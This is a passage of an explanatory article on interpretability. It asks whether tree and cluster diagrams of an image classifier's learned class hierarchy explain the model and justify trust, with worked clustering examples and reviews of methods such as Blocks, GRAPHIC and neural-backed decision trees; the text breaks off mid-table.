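# Do pictures of a model's learned hierarchy explain how it behaves?

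## What a hierarchy display shows and how one is built

A hierarchy display is a diagram, usually a tree, a nested grouping or a map, that shows how the classes, clusters or features of a trained machine-learning model are related. A display for an image model might put dog and cat on one branch and car and truck on another, then join the two branches at a root. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how trained models arrive at their outputs, make these diagrams for both image classifiers and language models.

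The disputed claim is that seeing a model's class or cluster tree lets a person understand the whole model and trust it with good reason. Versions of this claim are common. *Computing Class Hierarchies from Classifiers* (Kang and Lin, 2021) builds trees from a classifier's errors, and the first use it lists for them is to explain or justify the classifier. Neural-backed decision trees, which turn the last layer of a network into a tree, are also claimed to improve interpretability. The hope extends well beyond trees. *The State of the Art in Enhancing Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues, 2022) draws on 200 papers in its survey of visualisation as a way to raise trust.

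### From an input to a class score

A classifier is a model that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which compute in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and produces another list, which becomes the input to the next layer. The list a layer produces for a given input is that layer's representation of the input. *Unveiling Ontological Commitment in Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2024) describes representations as growing more abstract from layer to layer, with colours and textures in early layers and shapes and objects in later ones.

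The last layer gives each class a raw score, called a logit. A standard formula, the softmax, turns logits into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. If a photograph receives logits of 4 for dog, 3 for cat, 0 for car and −1 for truck, the probabilities are about 72, 26, 1.3 and 0.5 per cent. The layer produces all four scores at once, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. This final step has no tree in which "animal" is selected before "dog". A researcher adds the tree of classes afterwards, although the numbers used to build it may well come from inside the network.

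An explanation of a classifier can be local, covering a single prediction (for instance, which parts of a photograph led to the answer "dog"), or global, describing how the model behaves on all its inputs. A class tree is global because the same tree describes the model whatever the photograph. This breadth is much of the tree's appeal, but it also makes the tree harder to check, because no single prediction can confirm or refute it.

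### Joining the closest pair

To build a tree, a researcher needs a distance between each pair of classes. The distance may come from the classes' average representations, from the last layer's weights for each class, or from how often the model misclassifies one as the other. Researchers then usually use agglomerative clustering, which starts with each class in its own group and repeatedly joins the two closest groups until only one remains.

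This example uses four classes with invented distances: dog–cat 2, car–truck 3, dog–car 8, dog–truck 9, cat–car 7 and cat–truck 8. The smallest distance is 2, so the algorithm joins dog and cat at height 2. It then needs a distance from this group to each remaining class. The rule for computing that distance is called a linkage. Average linkage takes the mean over all pairs with one member in each group, so the distance from {dog, cat} to car is (8 + 7)/2 = 7.5, and to truck it is (9 + 8)/2 = 8.5. The smallest distance is now 3, between car and truck, so they join at height 3. The mean of the four distances between the two remaining groups is (8 + 9 + 7 + 8)/4 = 8, so they join at height 8, which completes the tree.

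The finished drawing, called a dendrogram, places each merge at its height. The heights matter, but the left-to-right order of the leaves doesn't, because swapping the two branches at a joint doesn't change the tree. Cat can therefore appear beside car on the page even if the tree doesn't group them closely.

The cophenetic distance between two items is the height in the tree at which they first fall into the same group. Comparing these heights with the original distances shows what the tree keeps and discards.

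| Pair | Original distance | Cophenetic distance |
|---|---|---|
| dog–cat | 2 | 2 |
| car–truck | 3 | 3 |
| dog–car | 8 | 8 |
| dog–truck | 9 | 8 |
| cat–car | 7 | 8 |
| cat–truck | 8 | 8 |

The tree replaces the different distances between animals and vehicles with a single value. Distances read off such a tree always satisfy the ultrametric condition, which means that among any three items, the two largest distances are equal. In symbols, d(a, c) ≤ max(d(a, b), d(b, c)). The original distances among dog, car and truck are 8, 9 and 3, which break this condition because the two largest differ. In the tree they are 8, 8 and 3.

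The cophenetic correlation, which is the ordinary correlation between the two columns of the table, measures how much the flattening distorts the distances. Both columns have a mean of about 6.17. The products of their deviations from that mean sum to 40.83, and the squared deviations sum to 42.83 for the original distances and 40.83 for the tree. The correlation is therefore 40.83/√(42.83 × 40.83), or about 0.976. On these numbers, the tree is a good summary of the distances, but the correlation does not measure how well the distances summarize the model.

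### A tree from almost nothing

Now suppose that the four classes are all about equally far apart: dog–car 10.0, cat–truck 10.1, dog–cat 10.2, cat–car 10.2, dog–truck 10.3 and car–truck 10.3. There is no obvious hierarchy in these distances, but the algorithm still joins dog with car at 10.0, cat with truck at 10.1, and the two pairs at 10.25. The resulting tree has the same branching shape as the earlier one, with two pairs under a root. If the dog–cat distance falls by three per cent, from 10.2 to 9.9, the shape changes. The algorithm then joins dog with cat, adds car to them, and adds truck last.

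A printed tree is not evidence of hierarchy, because the algorithm prints one for any input. *Nested partitions from hierarchical clustering statistical validation* (2019) likewise notes that obtaining a dendrogram does not mean obtaining a nested partition of the data. The cophenetic correlation does not reveal the problem either. It is still about 0.92 for the six nearly equal distances, since a correlation takes no account of how small the differences are. The merge heights do distinguish the two trees. In the first, the root is at 8, far above the merges at 2 and 3, whereas in the second all three merges fall between 10.0 and 10.25. Many displays show only the branching and leave out the heights, so a viewer cannot tell the two cases apart.

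This weakness comes from the usual procedure, not from trees themselves. Kang and Lin designed their algorithm to merge more than two classes at a time. They prove that when every pair of classes has the same similarity score, it returns a flat tree with all classes directly under the root, which represents such data accurately.

Kimes, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Statistical Significance for Hierarchical Clustering*, test whether the splits in a tree are real, working down from the root. In one example, a merge joins a group of 43 points to a group of 53. They fit a single bell-shaped cloud to all 96 points, draw 1,000 artificial datasets from it, and cluster each with the same algorithm. Two per cent of the artificial datasets showed a stronger split than the real one when measured by merge height, and none did when measured by the tightness of the two groups, so the split is probably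 real. The artificial datasets are a null baseline, meaning the same analysis run on data where there is nothing to find.

In *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence*, Wu, Bien and Panigrahi (2025) raise a related concern that always merging the closest pair of groups makes the tree highly sensitive to small changes in the data. They instead choose each merge at random, with probability proportional to exp(−d/τ), where d is the distance between the two groups and τ controls the amount of randomness. Close pairs are usually chosen, but not always. They use these probabilities to derive a p-value for each merge, testing the null hypothesis that all the points in the two groups share one mean. On a 30-point example with two true clusters, their estimates of the number of clusters over 100 runs peaked strongly at two.

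These tests suit datasets with many points in each cluster, but class trees often have only one vector per class. In their simulations, Kimes and colleagues do not test any group of fewer than ten points, so in a tree of ten classes with one vector each, only the top merge would qualify. To test the lower branches, a researcher would have to keep the individual images instead of averaging them into one vector per class.

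### How the settings change the tree

Even where there is real structure, the tree depends on the researcher's choices. *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) lists the common linkages. Single linkage uses the smallest distance between members of two groups, complete linkage the largest, and average linkage the mean. Ward's linkage merges the two groups whose union least increases the squared spread within groups.

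The choice of linkage can change the tree even when the data stay the same. Suppose cat, dog, deer and horse lie along a line at positions 0, 2, 4.1 and 6.3. Every linkage first joins cat and dog. Single linkage then measures from the group's nearest member, dog, which is 2.1 from deer. That is less than the 2.2 between deer and horse, so deer joins the pets and horse joins last, forming a chain. Complete linkage measures from the farthest member, cat, which is 4.1 from deer, so deer and horse join each other instead, and the tree separates pets from hoofed animals.

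The effect also appears in real networks. *Probing clustering in neural network representations* (2023) compares linkage methods on representations from the next-to-last layer of VGG-16, an image network. It measures purity, the share of items that belong to the most common true class in their cluster. On a dataset called entity-13, purity was 0.368 for Ward's linkage, 0.337 for complete linkage, 0.324 for average linkage and 0.268 for single linkage. Identical representations therefore yielded different groupings, but purity scores a set of clusters and not the whole tree, so these figures do not show how much the branching differed. The researchers went on to use Ward's linkage because it had scored well.

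The choice of distance matters just as much. For the vectors a = (1, 1), b = (1, 0) and c = (5, 5), straight-line distance puts a closest to b, at a distance of 1. The dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results, makes a more similar to c, because a·c is 10 while a·b is only 1. Gray, Rubin-Delanchy and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical clustering with dot products recovers hidden tree structure*, show that this choice can determine whether an algorithm finds the right tree. They assume that the data arise from a hidden tree in which each node equals its parent plus independent variation averaging zero. Under that assumption, merging by the largest average dot product recovers the tree's merge heights increasingly well as the data grow in number and dimension at suitable rates, whereas average linkage and Ward's linkage on straight-line distances do not in general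 recover the tree. The correct choice therefore depends on an assumption about where the data came from, and we have no established assumption of that kind for the inside of a trained network.

Keser and colleagues extract class trees from CLIP, a family of models that matches images with text. They acknowledge that the right measure of similarity for CLIP's representations is unknown, so they treat it as a setting to tune, trying three distances and four linkages. They judge the resulting trees partly by how accurately each one sorts images into human-labelled classes. This is reasonable, but if a researcher picks the settings that agree best with human labels, the tree will resemble human categories partly because of that choice, and the resemblance cannot be credited entirely to the network.

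Kang and Lin, by contrast, applied a rival method, based on straight-line distances between rows of error counts, to one of their image networks and found the resulting tree "hard to justify". Their complaint is understandable, but they were judging the tree by how a sensible person would expect animals and vehicles to be grouped. If a network grouped classes oddly, even a good method would produce an odd tree.

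### What makes an explanation faithful

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately describes what the model does or computes, and an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Keser and colleagues illustrate this with two possible trees for frog, cat, dog and horse, one dividing the animals by biology and the other by the typical background of their photographs. Most viewers would prefer the first. If the network relies on backgrounds, though, the second is the faithful one, and it is also the one that would let users see that reliance.

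Researchers agree that explanations should be faithful, but the published criteria for measuring faithfulness contradict one another. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) illustrate this in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* with an invented model that gives a score of 20 to an input with four features. Three explanations, A, B and C, assign different importance to the features. The top two features are 1 and 2 for A, 2 and 3 for B, and 3 and 4 for C.

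| Criterion | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity: squared error in predicting how the score drops when one feature goes (lower is better) | 0 | 25.5 | 28 | A |
| Sufficiency: score lost when only the top two features remain (lower is better) | 19 | 13 | 14 | B |
| Comprehensiveness: score lost when the top two features go (higher is better) | 14 | 15 | 19 | C |

Each explanation scores best on one of the criteria. None of the criteria is mistaken, and better measurement would not make them agree. Shanklin and colleagues attribute the problem to the requirement that an explanation be accurate, which doesn't specify what claim about the model a reader should take from the explanation. "These two features matter" may mean that the features are enough to produce the answer or that the answer depends on them, and one can be true without the other. The choice of criterion therefore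 has to depend on what the explanation is for.

Their analysis covers only local explanations, but a class tree has the same gap, and probably a larger one. A branch joining dog and cat could mean that their representations lie close together, that the model often confuses the two, or that both classes draw on a part of the network that detects "animal". A tree may be accurate on one reading and quite wrong on another. Keser and colleagues choose a behavioural reading. They compare the model's accuracy when it assigns an image directly to the nearest class with its accuracy when the image has to pass down the tree, and treat a small drop as a sign of fidelity. This comparison is incomplete, because two procedures can be equally accurate and still make errors on different images.

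Another test asks what an observer can do with the explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, count an explanation as faithful if reading it makes an observer better at guessing the model's answers to similar questions. The observer sees a model's answer to one question and guesses its answer to a slightly different one, first without the model's explanation and then with it. The gain is the rise in accuracy divided by the largest rise possible:

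gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy goes from 70 to 79 per cent, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30 per cent. A negative gain means that the explanation misled the observer. Mayne and colleagues applied the test to explanations that 18 language models gave of their own answers, using 7,000 pairs of questions, and found gains between 11 and 37 per cent. Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all the observers guessed wrong after reading them. The observers were themselves language models and the explanations were sentences, so these figures do not apply to people looking at trees. The same method can be used for trees by showing a viewer the tree, presenting new images, and counting how often the viewer correctly predicts the model's answer.

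Passing this test would not show that the tree describes the model's inner workings. A tree built from the model's past confusions should help people predict new ones, even if none of its branches correspond to anything the network computes.

### Trust and warranted trust

If viewers report more trust in a model after seeing its tree, whether that is good depends on what caused the trust. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes trust, an attitude of the user, from trustworthiness, the model's capacity to do a stated job. Trust is warranted when trustworthiness causes it. The paper's example of unwarranted trust is a user who trusts a model because of its polished interface. Good interfaces and good models tend to go together because both cost money, but if someone secretly made the model worse, the interface and the user's trust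 would stay the same. The paper also cites a case in which an interface raised doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy.

A class tree can easily win trust the way a polished interface does, because it looks orderly and matches what the viewer already believes about dogs and trucks. A viewer might trust a good model for this reason, and that trust would be harmless but still unwarranted. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) allows for such cases when it notes that appropriate trust need not always be warranted. The same viewer could go on to trust a bad model because its tree looks just as orderly.

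When trust is warranted, people rely on a model more when it is right and less when it is wrong. Total reliance is a poor measure of this. In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. Without a tree, a viewer accepts 45 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones; with a tree, the viewer accepts 54 of the right and 36 of the wrong. Acceptance rises from 65 answers to 90, which a questionnaire would probably record as increased trust. But the number of answers the viewer judges correctly, by accepting a right one or rejecting a wrong one, falls from 65 to 58.

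Jacovi and colleagues propose measuring trust, changing the real quality of the model, and measuring trust again. If trust does not change, it did not depend on the model's quality. Research on visualisation has often relied on weaker evidence. Chatzimparmpas and colleagues sent a questionnaire to machine-learning practitioners, and most of the 27 who replied agreed that visualisation would help to raise trust. These answers are opinions about a hypothetical scenario, mostly from people who work in the field, and do not measure anyone's reliance on a model. The survey also uses "trust" and "trustworthiness" interchangeably, which erases the distinction at issue, although Chatzimparmpas and colleagues do ask what would guarantee that analysts are not deceived by false or unclear results.

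### Three questions for any hierarchy display

Whether a picture of a model's hierarchy justifies trust in the model depends on three questions, and a favourable answer to one does not settle the other two.

The tree's shape may reflect the choice of linkage, the distance measure or chance rather than structure in the model. Evidence that the structure is in the model would include branches that remain when those settings change, and a null baseline in which shuffled or random material does not produce a similar tree. Two-dimensional maps raise the same question, since reducing many dimensions to two distorts distances.

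Information can be present in a model's representation without affecting its output. Researchers often train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a layer's representations, and find that it can tell animals from vehicles. This shows that the distinction can be read from that layer, but not whether later layers use it. An intervention gives stronger evidence. Researchers can change the component of the representation that dog and cat supposedly share, then check whether the logits of both classes move as the tree predicts while those of car and truck do not change.

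Testing whether a hierarchy display helps viewers judge the model requires a study in which people predict the model's answers or pick out its errors, with and without the display. A stricter test would also show some participants a tree whose labels have been shuffled but still look plausible. If they trust the model as much and judge it as well as participants who see the real tree, then the real tree's effect did not depend on its accuracy.

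## Class trees drawn from a classifier's errors

A classifier's mistakes are convenient for building a class tree because a researcher can count them without examining the network's internals. If a network often labels cats as dogs but almost never as trucks, it seems reasonable to draw cats nearer to dogs. A confusion matrix records these counts. Each cell gives the number of photographs from one true class (the row) that the model assigned to one predicted class (the column). Correct answers lie on the diagonal.

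This invented matrix covers 100 photographs of each class, with the classes in alphabetical order.

| True class | Car | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 84 | 1 | 0 | 15 |
| Cat | 0 | 80 | 19 | 1 |
| Dog | 1 | 17 | 82 | 0 |
| Truck | 13 | 0 | 1 | 86 |

The model gets 68 of the 400 photographs wrong. If we reorder the rows and columns as cat, dog, car, truck, the counts stay the same, but 64 of the 68 errors now fall in two square blocks along the diagonal, one for pets and one for vehicles. Searching for an order that reveals such blocks is called seriation.

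With more classes, reordering the classes within a block can reveal smaller blocks. An animal block might contain a dog block, which might contain a terrier block. Each block becomes a branch of the tree, and the blocks inside it become smaller branches. Agglomerative clustering can build a similar tree from the bottom up by first joining the classes that the classifier most often confuses with each other.

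If each class kept its totals of errors made and received but the errors were otherwise random, about 51 per cent would fall within the two blocks. The actual share is 94 per cent. The difference, 0.43, is the grouping's modularity, a standard measure of how strongly a network's links are concentrated within groups.

### Two blocks in ImageNet

Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017), in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, built a program called Blocks to study confusion matrices with a thousand classes. They applied it to convolutional networks, which scan an image with small learned filters, and mainly to the well-known designs AlexNet and GoogLeNet. Both networks were trained on a version of ImageNet with about 1.2 million training photographs. Blocks displays the matrix beside a class tree, and lets the user open the photographs counted in any cell or see how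 strongly each neuron responds to each class.

After the classes were reordered, more than 98 per cent of the errors fell within two blocks, one of natural objects such as plants and animals and the other of artifacts such as vehicles and devices. If the two blocks were equal in size, random errors would stay inside a block only about half the time, so the top split is not due to chance.

The evidence for the lower branches is much weaker. The validation set has 50 photographs per class, and AlexNet misclassifies 42.6 per cent of them. That is about 21 errors per class, spread over 999 possible wrong answers, so a small block may be based on only a few photographs.

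The coarse groups also appeared early in training. The two large blocks were already visible after AlexNet's first epoch (one pass through the training data). Subgroups emerged in the second epoch, and by the end of training most of the remaining errors fell within narrow groups. Alsallakh and colleagues then trained linear probes on individual layers. Probes on early layers separated coarse groups almost as well as the network's output did, but separating similar classes required deeper layers.

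Some of this is arithmetic, since an answer that gets the class right also gets the group right, so a group score can never be lower than a class score. But that alone would not produce blocks in the errors, and the early blocks are good evidence that the network separates broad groups before narrow ones.

How the early layers use this information is less clear. In *ChannelExplorer*, Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen object that Blocks assumes early layers classify, whereas in modern networks they only extract primitive features for later layers. Both findings can be true, because edges and textures may be enough for a probe to tell fish from furniture even if the early layers don't sort images into those groups.

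### WordNet's tree and the network's errors

Blocks takes the tree it displays for ImageNet from WordNet, not from the network. WordNet is a database of English nouns arranged from general to specific, and it also supplied ImageNet's classes. When a dataset has a ready-made hierarchy, Blocks draws it and orders the matrix to match. The errors are then a fairly strong test of WordNet's groups, because nobody fitted those groups to the errors.

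If there is no such hierarchy, or if it reveals no blocks, the user runs a seriation algorithm on the whole matrix and then on each block. At each step, the user inspects the new blocks and adds them to the tree if they look plausible. The tree may therefore look sensible partly because of the user's choices, as with settings tuned to human labels.

WordNet's tree and the errors disagree in places. For example, "fruit" and "edible fruit" sit on different branches, but the network often confuses them. Alsallakh and colleagues also used errors outside the main blocks to find faults in the labels, which affect about 5 per cent of the classes. Some classes are duplicates, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and others name part of another class's object, such as "wing" and "airplane", so a network that confuses them has not necessarily learned anything wrong.

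Neither network used WordNet's hierarchy in training, yet their errors follow it. The networks may have learned the hierarchy, but a simpler explanation is that photographs of related things look alike. Two breeds of dog have similar fur and shapes and are often photographed on similar lawns, so almost any classifier that works from pixels will confuse them. Alsallakh and colleagues cite an earlier comparison by Deng and colleagues in which several classifiers showed the same kind of structure on ImageNet. If quite different methods make similar errors, the images probably explain much of the pattern.

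The errors also depend on the kind of images used. When Alsallakh and colleagues gave GoogLeNet greyscale versions of the photographs, precision (the share of photographs assigned to a group that belong there) fell by 60 points for fruit and 67 for dishes, but by only 3 for wheeled vehicles. The network now mistook food for tableware, cookware, fungus and fish. A viewer could have predicted little of this from a tree built from its errors on colour photographs. An error tree therefore describes how a network behaves on a particular set of images, although it appears to explain the network's behaviour in general.

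### Training a network on the hierarchy

Alsallakh and colleagues also tested whether the hierarchy could improve a network. They added side branches to AlexNet's convolutional layers and trained each branch to sort photographs into groups instead of classes. The branch on the first layer used three broad groups, and later branches used more. Training adjusted the network's weights using the errors from both the branches and the main output. They then removed the branches, which left a network of the same size and design as the original.

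| Measure | Ordinary training | Hierarchy-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 error | 42.6% | 34.33% |
| Top-5 error | 19.6% | 13.02% |

The new training cut top-1 error, the share of photographs for which the network's first guess is wrong, by about a fifth. It cut top-5 error, the share for which the true class is not among the five highest-scoring guesses, by a third.

Alsallakh and colleagues credit the whole gain to the hierarchy, because the finished networks have the same structure. But the branches also sent a training signal directly to the early layers, where the signal from the distant output can be weak, and the paper lists this as a benefit. Training the branches on arbitrary groups of the same sizes would show how much of the gain came from that signal alone, and the paper reports no such control.

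Even if the hierarchy caused the entire gain, the experiment shows only that it is a useful training signal, not that the original AlexNet uses it to classify images. If anything, such a large gain suggests that standard training had left much of the hierarchy unlearned.

### Neurons that ignore the branches

If a network classified images by following the tree, we might expect some of its neurons to respond to whole branches of classes. Blocks scores each neuron's relevance to a group by dividing the lower quartile of its responses to the group by the upper quartile of its responses to everything else. Suppose three quarters of wheeled-vehicle photographs produce a response above 6, and three quarters of all other photographs produce one below 2. The relevance is 6/2 = 3, and the neuron is a good detector of wheeled vehicles.

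Alsallakh and colleagues found that some neurons in one of GoogLeNet's deeper layers separated wheeled vehicles from other classes. But some neurons that responded to wheeled vehicles also responded strongly to mammals because they detected poses that the two groups share, even though the tree's top split separates mammals from vehicles. The tree's groups also share colour features and some texture features. No neuron responded much more to the "devices" group than to other classes, so the researchers infer that the network recognises each kind of device by its own features.

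The relevance score measures one neuron at a time, so it would miss a "device" feature spread over many neurons. The pose neurons are harder to reconcile with the tree. Suppressing one might lower the scores of some mammals and some vehicles together, which a reader would not predict from a tree that puts them on separate branches. The paper reports no such experiment.

*ChannelExplorer* also shows groups that follow appearance. It builds a separate class tree for each layer by measuring how much classes share their most active channels, where a channel is the output of one filter. In a network trained to tell real high-resolution photographs from generated ones, coral reefs resembled cliffs and orangutans resembled Persian cats, probably because of stony and furry textures. These similarities may well be accurate for a network whose task depends on texture, even though they look odd to a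 person.

Neither project offers much evidence about viewers. Alsallakh and colleagues report favourable comments from one outside expert, who had developed similar tools, and say a usability study is still needed. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues observed nine graduate students, who largely agreed on which classes the network confused. All nine used the tool, so the study cannot show whether it improved their judgement.

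### When there are too few errors

The more accurate a classifier is, the fewer errors there are from which to build a class tree. In *Visualizing Classification Structure of Large-Scale Classifiers*, Alsallakh, Yan and colleagues (2020) point out that a perfect classifier's confusion matrix would be empty off the diagonal, even if the classifier still treated some classes as more alike than others. They propose instead to calculate the correlation between each pair of classes' logits across all images. If the scores for dog and cat tend to rise and fall together, the classes count as similar, whether or not the model's final answers are right. The method needs no labels.

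The choice between logits and probabilities can also change the tree. With probabilities, most pairs of classes have almost no similarity and a few have a great deal, which can hide the large groups. With logits, clustering the 365 classes of a scene classifier produced an indoor block and an outdoor block, much like the hierarchy the dataset's creators had used. Alsallakh and colleagues acknowledge that more than one ordering is plausible and encourage users to try several.

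Their most instructive case is a classifier of 2,622 celebrities' faces. Clustering produced a tree that divided the celebrities first into men and women, then by features such as hair colour. Celebrities who usually wear glasses were also highly similar to one another, but the tree scattered them because each class can occupy only one place in it. A clustering method that allows overlapping groups put them together.

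The researchers then collected outside photographs of these celebrities without their glasses. The classifier's scores dropped significantly, and it often named the wrong person. The paper gives no figures for this test, and the new photographs may have differed from the old in more than the missing glasses. Still, the result is better evidence than a plausible picture, because the researchers predicted the failure from a group that the tree had broken up and then observed it.

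### Confusion graphs layer by layer

*The Confusion is Real* (Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues, 2026) keeps the confusion matrix but replaces the tree with a graph. Its method, GRAPHIC, also works on a network's inner layers, which do not produce class predictions. It trains a linear probe on a layer's representations, tests the probe on unseen images, and records the errors in a matrix. In the graph, each class is a point, and arrows run from the true class to the predicted one, weighted by the share of images the probe misclassified that way. An algorithm then looks for the grouping of classes with the highest modularity.

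The probe can learn from the images' true labels or from the labels the network predicts. Training on true labels measures how well a linear classifier can separate the classes at that layer. Training on predicted labels makes the probe imitate the network, and Fröhlich and colleagues prefer this for studying what the network has learned. But an error at an early layer is still the probe's error, and later layers may correct for it.

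Most of the experiments use CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. After one epoch, a convolutional network called ResNet-50 was right only 3.14 per cent of the time, and it assigned many images to a few classes, chiefly keyboard, sea and possum. When the researchers changed the order of the training data but kept the same starting weights, road and bear replaced sea and possum, so parts of the early picture depend on the order in which the network happened to see the data.

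The split between natural and man-made things is better supported. Fröhlich and colleagues measure it with assortativity, which approaches 1 when errors stay within a given set of groups and is near 0 when errors are unrelated to the groups. Assortativity for this split was already fairly high after the first epoch, in line with the results from Blocks. As a null baseline, they assigned classes at random to groups of the same sizes, and assortativity stayed close to zero in every layer throughout training. This is good evidence that the split comes from the network's errors and not from the method.

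The errors matched CIFAR-100's 20 official superclasses much less well, partly because those superclasses divide mammals among several groups, such as small mammals and large carnivores, whereas the network tends to confuse animals with other animals.

Some arrows revealed faults in the data. In an early layer of the trained ResNet-50, the probe often labelled flatfish as men, because many of the flatfish photographs show anglers holding up their catch. It did not label men as flatfish. By the last layer, flatfish no longer belonged to the group of human classes. A tree built from the final errors would probably miss this link, and even a tree that included it could not show that the confusion ran in only one direction.

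The network also confused maples with oaks, and the researchers noticed that the maples in the photographs usually had autumn leaves while the oaks were green. They recoloured the leaves in ten photographs. Six predictions changed, five of them between maple and oak in the direction expected from the new leaf colour. The test is small, but it supports the claim that leaf colour affects the predictions. The graph alone could not have suggested or supported that claim, because it shows only that the network confuses the two classes.

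To find out whether people make similar mistakes, Fröhlich and colleagues asked 31 participants to label the validation photographs of men, women, boys, girls and babies. The participants made fewer errors than the network but also mixed up boys, girls and babies. They gave repeated photographs the same label only 83 per cent of the time. Many of the network's errors in this group therefore probably reflect unclear images and labels. The study did not test whether the graphs help anyone understand or predict the network.

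GRAPHIC also requires someone to interpret the groups by hand. Training the probes for one layer at fifteen stages of the network's training took seven to nine hours on one of the graphics processors tested, or two to four with early stopping. Like every method that relies on errors, GRAPHIC has less to work with when a model makes few of them. The second network in the study, a vision transformer, ended with almost perfect accuracy on the training images, and its graph had so few arrows left that it was barely interpretable.

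### How far networks depart from human categories

The comparisons so far between networks' groups and human ones have relied on WordNet, official labels or the researchers' own sense of what belongs together. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, compared networks with people directly. They showed 473 participants sets of three photographs and asked which was the odd one out. Coarse sets had photographs from three different categories, fine sets had three from the same category, and class-boundary sets had two from one category and one from another. A network's odd one out was the photograph left after pairing the two with the most similar representations. Random guessing would match the participants' majority choice a third of the time.

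*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, gives the results for individual models. AlexNet is one of the designs studied with Blocks, and Inception v3 is a successor to GoogLeNet. ViT-L is a large transformer trained to classify ImageNet images, while DINOv2 learned from unlabeled images. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a multimodal language model, answered a written question about the photographs.

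| | Coarse | Fine | Class boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among people | 61.9% | 65.9% | 89.2% |
| AlexNet | 38.4% | 44.3% | 49.8% |
| Inception v3 | 36.1% | 35.8% | 82.3% |
| ViT-L | 35.5% | 40.8% | 93.7% |
| DINOv2 | 57.4% | 57.7% | 89.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.3% | 61.3% | 89.9% |

ViT-L is excellent at telling categories apart but barely better than guessing at how three different categories relate. In a smaller version of the same network, lizards lay close to some plants and fruits because of similarities in texture, colour or background. The newer models do much better on coarse sets, and Gemini 2.5 Pro comes close to the level of agreement among people.

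These results can be reconciled with the finding that 98 per cent of errors stay within natural objects or artifacts, because errors show only which classes a network mixes up, and most pairs among a thousand classes are hardly ever mixed up. A network could keep lizards and fruit apart in nearly all its answers and still represent lizards as closer to fruit than to dogs. Coarse sets test these distant relations, which errors reveal little about.

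A network may also hold the human groups in a few components of its representation that the other components outweigh. Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted a linear transformation to human judgements, which can strengthen such components. For SigLIP, a model trained on images with text, agreement on coarse sets rose from 50.2 to 68.0 per cent, so much of the human structure was already there in a weaker form. For ViT-L, agreement rose only from 35.5 to 41.8 per cent, so this kind of reweighting recovers little of the human arrangement in an ordinary classifier.

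Muttenthaler and colleagues then used a model fitted to human judgements to label ten million sets of three photographs, and trained several networks further on those labels. The networks' agreement with people on coarse sets rose to between 65.7 and 68.6 per cent. This is higher than the agreement among people because the networks are scored against the majority choice, which is easier to match than one person's answer. The retrained networks also did better in 32 of 40 tests of learning from a single example per class. As with the hierarchy-aware AlexNet, adding a hierarchy from outside helped, which suggests that ordinary training had not supplied all of it.

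An accurate tree of the representations in a network like ViT-L might well put lizards next to fruit, and a viewer who rejected it as implausible would be mistaken.

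## Neural-backed decision trees: a tree made from a network's last layer

A class tree would explain more if the model used it to compute its answers. *NBDT* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020) builds a tree from the weights of a trained classifier's last layer, then replaces that layer with the tree. The result, called a neural-backed decision tree, classifies a photograph through a series of choices, such as animal or vehicle. Wan, Dunlap and colleagues claim that it is about as accurate as the original network and that people can check its steps. They tested the second claim with user surveys. Their accuracy tables help to settle a separate question, whether the tree describes the network.

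### From class weights to a path

The last layer has a weight vector w for each class, with as many numbers as the representation x that the layer receives. The class's logit is the dot product of w and x, usually plus a constant called a bias. Classes whose weight vectors point in similar directions tend to get high logits for the same photographs, so it is reasonable to treat them as related. The method has four steps.

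1. The researchers scale each class's weight vector to length 1 and apply agglomerative clustering, which gives a tree with one class at each leaf.
2. Each leaf keeps its class's weight vector. Each inner node gets the mean of the weight vectors of all the leaves below it.
3. For a new photograph, each node takes the dot product of x with each child's vector. A softmax over the children turns these scores into probabilities.
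4. The probability of a class is the product of the probabilities along the path from the root to its leaf. The class with the highest product is the answer.

A conventional decision tree follows the more likely child at each node and never returns to the other branch. Wan and colleagues call this hard inference and call their own rule soft inference. They prefer soft inference because it lets a confident choice low in the tree outweigh an uncertain one near the root.

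Ordinary training adjusts the weights to separate single classes, not groups of classes. The researchers therefore train the network with an extra term, the tree supervision loss:

loss = β × (−log p_network) + ω × (−log p_tree)

Here p_network is the probability that the usual softmax gives the correct class, and p_tree is the correct class's path probability. The weight ω starts at zero and grows during training while β shrinks, because adding the tree term too early slowed learning. Since p_tree is a product, its logarithm is a sum with one term for each step on the correct path, so every uncertain step adds to the loss. The researchers build the tree from the original network, then train the final model to fit it.

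### Each node averages its classes' logits

Suppose that m classes lie below a node. If we leave out the biases, the node's score is

x · (w₁ + … + wₘ)/m = (x · w₁ + … + x · wₘ)/m

Each term x · w on the right is a logit, so the node's score is the mean of its classes' logits. Wan and colleagues use this identity in their program, which needs only the logits from the network. The "animal" node's score is therefore an average of the scores for dog, cat and the other animals, rather than the output of a separate animal detector.

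In an invented example, a photograph gets logits of 4 for dog, 1 for cat, 3 for car and 3 for truck. The animal node scores (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 and the vehicle node scores 3, so the probabilities at the root are 0.38 for animal and 0.62 for vehicle. Dog gets 0.95 under animal, while car and truck get 0.5 each under vehicle.

| | Dog | Cat | Car | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
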